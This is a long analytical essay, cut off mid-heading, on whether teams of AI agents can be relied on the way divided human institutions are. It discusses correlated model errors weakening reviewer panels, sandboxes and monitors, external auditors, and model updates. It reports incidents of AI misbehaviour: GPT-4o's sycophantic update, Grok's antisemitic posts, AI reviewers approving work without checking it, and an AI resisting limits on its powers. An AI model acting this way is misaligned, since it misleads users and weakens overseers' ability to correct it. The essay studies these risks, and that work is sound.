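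*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how 1,000 AI agents reconstructed a proof of Fermat's theorem in 28.7 hours. Within ten minutes, the lead agent had set up tables for tasks, plans and finished work. It later postponed 47 of the harder statements so that almost every helper could work on ten easier ones. One agent had estimated a less than 1% chance of finishing the hardest part. The lead eventually assigned about 750 helpers to that part, and they broke it into 2,418 smaller tasks and proved it.

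The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so they did not have to trust one another's proofs. An agent could fail many times without weakening the final result. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, the automatic check was faulty, so it approved bad work and passed it on as an example. Anthropic also ran each agent in a sealed environment without internet access. One program checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

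This is strong evidence that a large team can be capable and produce correct work. It is weaker evidence about conduct, because the agents had no reason to sacrifice anyone's interests to complete the proof. Mathematics also suits teams unusually well, since agents can prove many parts at once. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) compared 180 arrangements of agents and found that teams did much better on tasks that agents could divide up and do at the same time, but worse on tasks whose steps had to be done in order.

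*Artificial Organisations* (2026) comes closer to showing a team that behaves better than its members. It argues that human institutions don't rely on perfect employees, and applies the same idea to AI by giving writing agents and checking agents access to different information. The software enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the agents following instructions. The paper reports that with this structure, unreliable agents behaved reliably as a team. The sepsis teams with a safety lead and a written specification are a more modest example, as they did about as well as a careful single agent. In both cases the improvement came from how people organised the team, and nothing suggests that adding more agents would have produced it.

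### Tests for the whole team

The developer of the water service should therefore test it as residents will use it. It could feed the sensors a week of readings with one dangerous day and check the resulting advice. It could also give the same readings to a single instance that does the whole job, to see whether dividing the work has made the advice worse. Average results are not enough, because one bad week could poison people. Srinivasan and colleagues looked at the worst tenth of runs as well as the mean for this reason.

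Other tests would have to interfere with the team. The developer could make one instance doubt a reading and check whether the doubt reaches the resident. It could also put a false figure in the shared record, mark it as approved, and count how many instances use it in their work. It could then withdraw the figure and count how many still use it. These tests would also show whether the instances trust one another's work too readily.

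Developers should test a team of agents at the size they plan to use. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) acknowledges a lot of uncertainty about how agents will interact at scale. Some failures appear only in large groups, so testing a single agent won't reveal them. When Anthropic put 100 agents on one shared machine while preparing for the Fermat experiment, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

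## What keeps divided institutions reliable, and how much of it AI systems have

Nobody can put a court or a water utility through many trial runs before it opens. People rely on these institutions anyway, even though their officials compete for money and power and a few are dishonest. Much of this confidence comes from limits on what any one official can do. According to premise 4 of the argument under test, AI systems do not clearly have such limits.

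### Relying on the structure

A patient lets a surgeon she has never met operate on her because she relies on the medical school that selected him, the hospital that monitors his results and the authorities that could end his career. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann called this system trust, and Anthony Giddens used the idea to explain how people live with institutions too large to know personally. In this report's terms, it is mostly reliance, because the patient does not have to think that "the system" has promised her anything.

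*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) applies the idea to AI. Most people never choose the AI systems that affect them, often don't notice them, and could not assess them all if they did. Knowles and Richards therefore think the public can only relate to "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules that bind AI companies and the bodies that enforce them, rather than any one company. Following Giddens, they look for signs that people recognise (such as a doctor's white coat), norms that carry visible penalties, and people with the power to enforce those norms. Patients would have less reason for confidence if anyone could wear a white coat, or if the hospital never disciplined anyone.

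On this view, people need auditors who can examine a system and have the authority to act on what they find. Explaining to the public how a model works would do little good, and might even do harm by implying that people have to judge the model for themselves.

This is a theory of what makes people confident, and a weak inspection with an impressive certificate might also make them confident. Knowles and Richards reply that organisations are pushed to deserve trust when they have to earn it. But that works only if somebody can tell a real inspection from one done for show, so we have to ask how a structure constrains the people inside it.

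### Rivals who check one another

James Madison took up this question when he defended the proposed United States Constitution. In *Federalist 10* (1787) he used "faction" more narrowly than it is used here, to mean a group whose shared passion or interest conflicts with other people's rights or the good of the community. He thought that competing interests were bound to arise in any civilised nation, and that a body of men was even less fit than a single man to judge its own cause.

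Madison's remedy was a larger republic. It contains more interests, so a majority is less likely to share one, and people who do share one find it harder to act together. The scattered robbers in the city posed little danger for much the same reason.

*Federalist 51* (1788) adds a remedy inside the government, which is to give the people who run each department both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. They also need a secure income, because judges whose pay depended on the legislature would be independent in name only. In the essay's words, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Officials don't have to be virtuous, as long as they want to keep their own powers.

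### A Crown that could not rewrite its debts

In 1617 King James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, refused to repay the loan and made the lenders renew it. They waited until 1628 for their money. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, use such cases to explain why the English Crown found it so hard to borrow. A ruler can make promises credible by building up a record of keeping them, but this tends to fail in wartime, when a king who may lose his throne cares little about what he will pay to borrow in ten years. A ruler can instead accept limits that prevent him from breaking his word.

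England adopted such limits after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when William III replaced James II. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges who displeased it. Parliament could authorise spending only for purposes the Crown had proposed. It also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on new loans. From 1694 the Bank of England, which belonged to the government's lenders, handled the loan accounts.

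The government paid 14% on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, 6% to 8% by the end of the decade, and 3% in the 1730s. Its debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. North and Weingast conclude from the lower rates on a much larger debt that lenders had come to regard the government's promises as much safer.

Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, agrees that dividing power helps on average, but argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Most members of Parliament were landowners, and taxes on land helped service the debt, so they could have gained from a default. The lenders were safe only because they belonged to the Whig party, a coalition that also agreed on religion and foreign policy. In 1710 the rival Tories took over the ministry and then won the House of Commons. The constitution had not changed, but Bank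 of England stock fell by 20% in about four months and the government had to pay more to borrow. Interest rates fell again after the Whigs won both houses in 1715.

Peace had also returned by then, which would have lowered rates whoever was in power. From a small number of loans, Stasavage estimates that rates were about two percentage points lower when the Whigs controlled both houses than when the Tories did. In *Partisan politics and public debt* (2007), he dates the real consolidation of the government's credit to 1715. France is a clearer example, because one proposal for limited government there in 1715 was meant to make it easier to repudiate the royal debt.

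Other historians dispute the figures themselves. Sussman and Yafeh's own *Constitutions and Commitment* finds that the risk premium on British debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, still defends 1688 as a turning point but credits different reforms.

The safest conclusion is that dividing power protects a promise when someone who wants it kept can block those who don't. The council's promise about lead pipes was safe because the Reds wanted it kept and had a veto. Giving an AI reviewer a veto in the water service would help only if the reviewer objected to the right things.

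### Five reviewers and one blind spot

Madison's large republic needs many different interests as well as many people. A million instances of one model might amount to a single interest.

Suppose the developer gives the water service five AI reviewers, each of which misses 10% of faulty reports. If their misses are independent, all five miss the same faulty report with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, such as accepting any weekly average below the legal limit. Then all five miss the same 5% of faulty reports. Each reviewer also misses about 5.3% of the rest, and if those misses are independent, all five miss one of these reports less than once in a million. Together, the reviewers therefore miss about 5% of faulty reports, 5,000 times the rate if all their misses were independent.

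| Number of reviewers | All miss the fault, if independent | All miss the fault, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

The second reviewer catches nearly half of the faults that the first one misses, and the other three add almost nothing.

A shared disposition would also change the resident's chances of robbery. If she meets 500 people, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being a robber, she can expect 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05 robberies. If all 500 share one disposition, with a 1-in-10,000 chance that it is a robber's, the expected number is the same, but there is now a 1-in-10,000 chance that everybody robs her, and otherwise nobody does. Her chance of being robbed at all falls from 4.9% to 0.01%, but the harm if it happens is much greater. She could recover from losing a purse, but not from 500 robberies, and there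 would be no honest passer-by to help her.

### How often models fail together

Real models share some of their mistakes, but not all. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

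Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the sort of panel a developer might use to review work. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence related to another, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that such a panel is worth:

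effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The five reviewers with the blind spot have a correlation of about 0.47, so they are equivalent to about 1.7. This example is close to what Kohli measured.

Using only the best judge from each family did not help, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some items were ambiguous, but even where at least 80% of people agreed on the answer, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli estimates that panels of people would be about twice as independent as the models.

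A majority vote among models can even do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

Voting does better when the models write programs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then had groups of three or five programs vote on each output. Voting achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when a single model had written all the programs in a group.

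People share blind spots as well. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers wrote the same missile-launch program without talking to one another, and their programs still tended to fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Two or more of the agents' 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

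Developers can partly choose how independent their models are. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured the similarity of two models by how much space a compression program saved when it compressed their answers together, since shared patterns make this saving larger. Across 38 models, the least similar pairs had about half as much correlated failure as the most similar pairs, after correction for chance. Differences in the meaning of the answers predicted correlated failure much less well.

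Adding a different kind of evidence may make a check more independent than adding a different model. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a method for spotting when a panel of AI judges is likely to have missed the same false claim, so that the claim can be checked against outside evidence. In the water service, that could mean testing a water sample for lead, since the result doesn't depend on any habits the reviewers share in reading reports.

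### Powers, records and penalties

Software permissions can separate powers more strictly than a constitution can, since a determined minister may find a way around constitutional rules. But one developer usually chooses the model for both the writer and the reviewer, writes their instructions and sets their permissions, and can change all of these. The reviewer is then about as independent as a judge whose salary depends on the legislature. Like the English Crown before 1688, the developer can make a promise and then change its terms.

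Giving someone outside the company control of one step would be a real division of power. For example, the service might need the utility chemist's approval before withdrawing a warning about lead. Stasavage's argument applies to her too, because her veto protects residents only if she cares about the warning.

AI reviewers also lack the ambition that Madison counted on. An official defends her department partly because she enjoys running it. In team experiments, AI reviewers often approved work without checking it properly. A developer could try to train instances to guard their own roles, but an AI system that resisted any reduction in its powers would be harder to correct when it was wrong. It may therefore be better if only the people who hold the vetoes have this ambition.

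AI systems can keep clearly better records than human institutions. Software can save every message between instances, every reading they received and every version of their instructions, while the minutes of a meeting leave out what people agreed in the corridor. But even a complete log shows only what an instance read and wrote, not why the network produced that output. The people who need the log may also be unable to see it. Knowles and Richards observed in 2021 that companies mostly documented AI for their own purposes and followed published guidelines only if they wished.

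Penalties are harder to reproduce in AI systems. Alfano and Huijts, in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, explain that people care about their reputations because others will hear how they behaved and may refuse to deal with them again. Villages can rely largely on gossip for this, but large institutions need other means, such as disciplinary hearings. An AI instance that stops running after its task has no later dealings to lose. A developer can retrain a model after it behaves badly, but a penalty is supposed to deter bad behavior beforehand. The developer does have money and a reputation to lose, so the law may be able to put pressure on the developer instead.

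### Changing the rules and changing supplier

A rule gives much less assurance if those in power can easily change it. Changing a public utility's charter may take months of open debate, during which residents can object. But a developer can replace an AI model or rewrite its instructions overnight, and residents who use it may see no sign of the change.

Slowness can also do harm. If the service were reporting poisoned water as safe, a three-month consultation would delay the correction. One answer is to let the developer add warnings immediately but require public notice before it loosens a standard.

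People can also protect themselves by leaving. By the 1630s the Stuart kings had treated their lenders so badly that no one in London or abroad would lend to them. The resident has only one water main, but she could switch to another AI service in a minute. Switching protects her only if the new service has different faults.

Kim and colleagues simulated this problem with 20 firms hiring for the same job. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so not all of the difference is a fault. But if one firm's model underrates an applicant, the other firms' models may underrate her too.

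Replacement has a similar limit. When a utility dismisses a careless chemist, the next one will probably have different habits, but a developer that replaces a careless instance with another copy of the same model gets the same dispositions again.

### Outside auditors

Outside audits help keep divided institutions reliable, and governments and companies are now trying to set them up for AI. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the six companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. They are also to announce by then how their internal controls will monitor the models' alignment and keep the models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways.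 Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance.

These dates are part of carrying out an accord that the companies signed at the White House in September. CBS News, in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, describes the accord's standards as voluntary, though President Trump called them "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the government's new task force may consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Democratic critics replied that a task force is no substitute for enforceable safeguards.

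The companies will hire the auditors, which raises Madison's worry about pay. An auditor that can lose the contract by writing an unwelcome report has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce the pressure by choosing the auditor or by fixing its term in advance. Alfano and Huijts describe vouching as making oneself accountable for another's failure. On their account, an auditor vouches for a system only if it stands to lose something when it approves a dangerous one.

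An auditor of the water service would also need to test the whole service, not just the model. The agreement refers to model safety, but a sound model can be part of a faulty system. Knowles and Richards made this point about AI components in general, and added that a system can be sound despite a faulty component if another part compensates.

### Running the same committee twice

AI systems have some supports for reliability that no institution has ever had. Kohli gave the same nine AI judges the same 1,000 items again with the question reworded, and then with the possible answers in reverse order. A committee can't be retested this way because its members would remember the first meeting. Developers can also change one instruction while keeping everything else the same to see what difference it makes, and they can simulate emergencies that would be too dangerous to stage at a real utility.

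Copies of a model are poor checks on one another because they are similar, but that similarity is useful in testing. A test of one instance is evidence about every instance that runs the same model with the same instructions and tools, whereas we learn little about a chemist's colleagues when she passes an examination. Testers can therefore find a blind spot that all the copies share by examining one of them.

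Corrections spread just as widely. When a utility changes a procedure, it has to train its staff, and some of them will keep using the old one. The developer of the water service can replace the weekly average with a daily maximum, and every copy will use the new rule that afternoon. If the logs are complete, the developer can also find and warn every resident who received the wrong advice.

A mistaken correction would reach everyone just as quickly, and so would any side effects of retraining. The developer can limit the damage by trying the new version in one district first and keeping the old one running in the others. Residents of the other districts would get any improvement later, but a bad change could not affect the whole city at once.

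## Whether a good record still counts after the system changes

When the developer of the water service replaces the weekly average with a daily maximum, the service improves, but its record goes out of date because last year's thousand sound reports came from a system that worked differently. People judge officials, institutions and AI systems mostly by past conduct, since few people can examine a conscience or a neural network. But past conduct justifies confidence only if something makes future conduct likely to resemble it.

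A person's record helps predict what she will do because character usually changes slowly. If the chemist has reported honestly for ten years, she will probably do so next week. Debt or illness might change her suddenly, but her colleagues would have a chance to notice, and they would not all change with her.

An institution's charter, training and customs can lead new staff to act as their predecessors did. Suppose a tenth of the utility's staff leave each year, and everyone is equally likely to go. After ten years only about 35% of the original staff remain, but in any one year nine-tenths of the staff already know how to do the work and can teach the newcomers. If everyone left on the same day, then even if the utility kept its name, its record would be much weaker evidence of how it would perform.

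An AI system can change that abruptly every few weeks. A long conversation may shift a model's persona for one user, but an update affects every conversation from the start. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 and that conversations begun with it continued automatically on newer models. One name can also cover two models at once. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), "GPT-5.6 Sol" was a new model in ordinary chats but still the July version in Codex, the company's programming tool. Good results in one product therefore came from a different model than the one used in the other.

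### What a thousand clean tasks are worth

Suppose the water service has completed 1,000 independent tasks without a failure. If it fails on a fraction p of tasks, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.3% and smaller when p is higher. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives a good approximation of this limit.

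Now suppose the developer replaced the model after task 900. If nothing shows that the relevant behaviour carried over, only the last 100 tasks are evidence about the present system, and the bound rises to about 3%. The new model may be better than the old one, but we know much less about it.

It also matters that the tasks are independent. If 1,000 residents ask about the same sensor reading on the same morning, their questions are closer to one task than to 1,000.

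The calculation also assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives two ways a series of tests without failures can mislead. All the inputs may have been easy, or the procedure for choosing them may never have produced the kind that makes the software fail.

This assumption is most likely to be wrong for rare, high-stakes tasks. Suppose one task in 1,000 involves a real contamination emergency. Even a service that failed in every emergency would have a 37% chance of a clean record over 1,000 tasks, because that is the chance that no emergency comes up. If five emergencies had come up and the service had handled them all, we could say with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 45% of them. Lowering that limit to 0.3% would take 1,000 emergencies, all handled successfully, or about a million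 tasks with no change to the system in the meantime.

Engineers face a similar problem when they want to use a product with a good service history in a new setting. They call the case for doing so a proven-in-use argument. In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) quote a recommendation that, for the two most demanding safety levels, a product should have a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience with different equipment, and detailed documentation of even minor changes. Ten thousand copies of an AI model could together run for a million hours in just over four days, but they would still lack two years' experience of varied conditions, and few developers leave a model unchanged for that long.

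### Old failures and old successes

A bad record may still be worth keeping after a system changes, even if a good one can lapse. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright about deciding how much more testing a repaired program needs. Keeping the whole record, including the failure, and assuming that the repair changed nothing can be more cautious than discarding the record and starting again.

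Suppose the service fails on its tenth task, the developer repairs it, and it then completes 100 tasks. If we start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the 100 tasks alone give a 95% probability that the rate is below 2.9%. Adding the failure and the nine earlier successes raises that bound to 4.2%.

A cautious person will therefore disregard a system's old successes unless there is reason to think the behaviour carried over, but will keep counting its old failures until there is reason to think the repair worked. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), for example, reports that an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. After that update, judging ChatGPT by its earlier answers to people in distress would have been too pessimistic.

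### The update that flattered

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

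The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations measured sycophancy. The company released the update anyway, and did not announce it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. By Sunday the problem was clear, so OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

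GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT under the same name for almost a year. A user who had found it frank in March had no reason to doubt it on the last weekend of April, and no notice that it had changed. OpenAI deserves credit for withdrawing the new version quickly, and no utility could have restored its old staff in a day. But OpenAI could reverse the change only because it had kept the old version and knew which one to restore.

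### Changes made around the model

A system's conduct can also change while its model stays the same. In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to make statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa (The Decoder, 2025). xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions on 14 May (part of its explanation appears in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, 2025). The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

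xAI did not name the person responsible. But in the statement that IT-Online quotes, the company admitted that the change had bypassed its review process and promised checks to stop employees from altering the instructions without review. The cause was therefore inside the company and not in the model. Grok's earlier answers could not have warned users about this, because they were no evidence of who could rewrite the instructions at night.

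The company's record was more informative. The Decoder notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. In July, less than two months after the company promised new checks, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed a code update, which it said had restored old instructions for 16 hours. xAI did not call this change unauthorised, so the cause was different, but in each case the company had failed to control what went into its product.

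A milder case from 2026 shows how hard such changes can be to detect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to three changes made in March and April. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, then later reversed this. A bug made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, so it seemed forgetful. A new instruction then limited the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with this instruction, but one test in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop in performance. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

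Anthropic found it hard at first to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and had faced the same problem earlier with three unrelated bugs, described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Individual users are even less able to detect a change. Suppose an update raises the water service's failure rate from 0.1% to 1%. A resident who asks one question a day has a 37% chance of seeing no failure in the next 100 days. A developer that handles 100,000 questions a day would see about 1,000 failures a day instead of 100, if it could recognise them.

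Some updates make a model better in one respect and worse in another. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Users who had checked the model's facts during the three weeks before the update had tested the version it replaced.

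### Carrying evidence across an update

Unlike a utility, a developer whose software has saved the inputs to the first 900 tasks can give them to the new model and check the answers before releasing it. If all 900 answers are correct, the developer regains much of the lost evidence in an afternoon.

A replay like this can detect changes only in the behaviour it measures. If OpenAI had replayed a year of conversations with the April update and checked only whether the facts were right, it could have missed the flattery. A model may also do well on old tasks because its training included them. The developer needs to run the replay even when a change is small, since a single instruction about length was enough to make Claude Code worse.

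We can also judge a developer by how well it changes its system, as we might judge a utility by how it trains new staff. That record still counts after an update, but it grows slowly. If a developer has made 20 updates without a harmful one, and we treat them as independent, we can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 14% of its updates are harmful. Even if a system has completed millions of tasks, its developer may have only a short record of changing it safely.

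### Would another AI agent notice?

Much of the reliance in an AI team is between agents, which may have to decide whether to check a teammate's work. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured how a teammate's record affects this decision. Chen calls a reduction in checking "trust", though in the terms used here it is reliance.

In Chen's game, four agents try to escape a room by giving a four-part password. Each agent gets one arithmetic puzzle, whose answer is one part of the password. For the other parts, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. It can pay a coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it itself. If an agent volunteers the right password, the survivors escape, but a wrong password eliminates the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth,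 called D, followed a script that determined when it was wrong.

Chen compared agents that remembered earlier games with agents on the same model that did not. When D was always right, memory reduced checking by roughly 60% to 85% in the four more capable models. Claude Opus 4.6 made 4.9 checks per game without memory and 1.3 with it, and GPT-5.1 made 2.8 and 0.4. Memory reduced checking only modestly in GPT-5.4-mini and hardly at all in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash's constant checking did not keep it safe. In the games where D sometimes failed, 99% of Flash's eliminations happened because nobody volunteered.

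Checking increased after D made mistakes, then fell only gradually as D became reliable again. The timing of the mistakes mattered more than their number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at D after two failures in a row, but only 24% when the two failures came several games apart.

Chen did not test what happens when a different agent takes D's place. In the closest test, D answered correctly for three games and then failed in the next two, which is how a bad replacement might look to its teammates. The more capable models started checking more after the failures. But by the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D, compared with 55% when the two failures had come at the start. D's early successes seem to have made Opus more lenient, though a replacement would not have earned that leniency. GPT-5.1 did the opposite and checked D more when the failures came after a good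 start.

An agent that has stopped checking is also unlikely to notice a replacement. When D was reliable, the three Opus agents together checked its puzzle about once in six games, and the GPT-5.1 agents about once in 17, an estimate based on multiplying the average number of checks by the share aimed at D. A wrong answer in the game could soon become apparent by eliminating a volunteer, but a wrong report about lead in the water service might harm people for years without any visible sign. A replacement that failed only occasionally would be even harder to notice, because scattered failures aroused less suspicion.

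Researchers could test this directly by changing D's behaviour while keeping its name, and by changing its name while keeping its behaviour. They could also tell the agents that D had been updated, and see whether they went back to checking it as much as they would a stranger.

Until then, developers can build the caution into the software. Suppose agents check one in 20 of a teammate's results, and after an update the teammate is wrong 10% of the time. On average, they will catch the first error after 200 results, or after ten if they check every result. They could check everything after each update, then return to lighter checking once the new version has a record. But the software has to report every update to them, including changes to instructions and settings that don't change the model's name.

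## Who answers for an AI system, and what reliance on it is reasonable

If an overnight update made the water service report unsafe water as safe, the residents who drank it would want someone to explain what happened and pay for the harm. If they asked the service itself, an instance would probably apologize, but it would lose nothing by doing so, and the apology would not bind the version running tomorrow. People trust a party they can hold to its commitments, so the residents need to know who that party is.

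### Friends and services

Schneier (2023), in *AI and Trust*, argues that a human being is always responsible for what an AI system does. He separates interpersonal trust, which depends on a person's morals and reputation, from social trust, which depends on laws and security technologies that make strangers predictable. You count on a friend's character when you ask them to take a parcel across town, but on a system when you pay the post office, and only a system can deliver parcels all over the world. Schneier equates social trust with reliability and predictability, so social trust is mostly what we have been calling reliance.

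People confuse trusting a person with trusting an institution because they use one word for both. Companies profit from the confusion, which is why they have mascots and chatty social media accounts. Schneier expects AI to make the confusion worse, because an AI system talks like a person even though it works like a bureaucracy. When a chatbot recommends a hotel, its maker may be taking a fee from the hotel, and the friendly conversation makes users less likely to suspect this. He calls such services double agents because they seem to work for the user while also working for their owners.

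He therefore wants laws to bind the people and companies that control AI, rather than the AI itself. Doctors and lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests, and he would put similar duties on those who handle our data. He also wants governments, universities or non-profit groups to build public models that are accountable to voters as well as to the market.

One of Schneier's reasons is that AI systems have no agency, which is a stronger claim than he needs. A dog has goals of its own, and we still hold its owner responsible when it bites someone. Schneier could accept that some AI systems are agents in a modest sense and keep his conclusion, which he limits to the near future.

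A bigger difficulty is that Schneier regards companies as services too, which he thinks behave only as well as the law and their reputations force them to. If so, the resident can't trust the developer any more than she can trust its product, and she will never meet the people who work there. Schneier tells her whom to sue, but she ultimately depends on the law that lets her do so.

### What a machine would need to answer for itself

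In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, uses the case to introduce responsibility gaps. Following Johannes Himmelreich, he says a gap occurs when an agent that we don't hold responsible does something a person would be responsible for doing, and nobody else is fully responsible for it.

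We could close the ferry company's gap by holding the company itself responsible. List thinks AI systems can leave similar gaps, since the designers, owners and operators may all have taken proper care before a system did harm. But wanting a culprit doesn't produce one, or we could blame a hurricane for the damage it does. He sets three conditions that anything must meet before we can hold it responsible:

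- Moral agency: it can judge which of its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to assess its choices, or reasonable access to that information.
- Control: it can choose between its options.

Well-organised companies can meet these conditions through compliance departments and ethics committees, and outsiders can argue with them about what they ought to do. List sees no reason in principle why an electronic system couldn't meet them too, though he did not think the systems of 2021 did. Today's language models seem closer, since they can discuss ethics at length, but the first condition also requires a system's judgement to guide its conduct. The software team whose documents promised less misinformation while its code promoted more would have failed that condition.

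List proposes that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system meets these conditions or a legal representative takes on full responsibility for it. Assets or insurance would back that responsibility, much as an AI-run company's own funds might. If society wants to use a system that can't be a moral agent, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if not negligent. He also favours a recorder like an aircraft's, so investigators can reconstruct how the system reached a decision.

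### Paying without blaming

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List in the same journal, argues that his conditions would keep useful machines out of hospitals. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 5% of patients and a program misdiagnoses 3%, but the program has no capacity for moral judgement. Banning the program would then mean 200 more wrong diagnoses among 10,000 patients. Under the reply's approach, regulators could keep checking such a program and withdraw it if it became dangerous.

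List would allow the program if someone accepted liability for it, but the reply argues that this is unfair. A responsibility gap exists only because nobody was fully responsible for the harm, so a law that makes someone answer for all of it holds them responsible for more than they did. A company is made up of its members, some of whom have agreed to a legal role that carries this risk. Nobody has that relationship to an AI program that keeps changing after it is sold. The reply instead suggests no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would compensate patients without blaming anyone.

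Holding a developer liable is less unfair if it sells the water service for profit, because it chose to expose residents to the risk and can include the cost of insurance in its price. The reply considers a version of this argument, in which developers accept liability in exchange for permission to build, and objects that this only applies ordinary company law to a new product. That objection matters to whether AI needs new principles, but the resident needs to know only that someone has agreed to answer for the service.

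Insurance would pay her medical bills, but it would give the developer little reason to take more care unless premiums rose after failures. It also would not require anyone to explain what went wrong.

### A false tip about a murder

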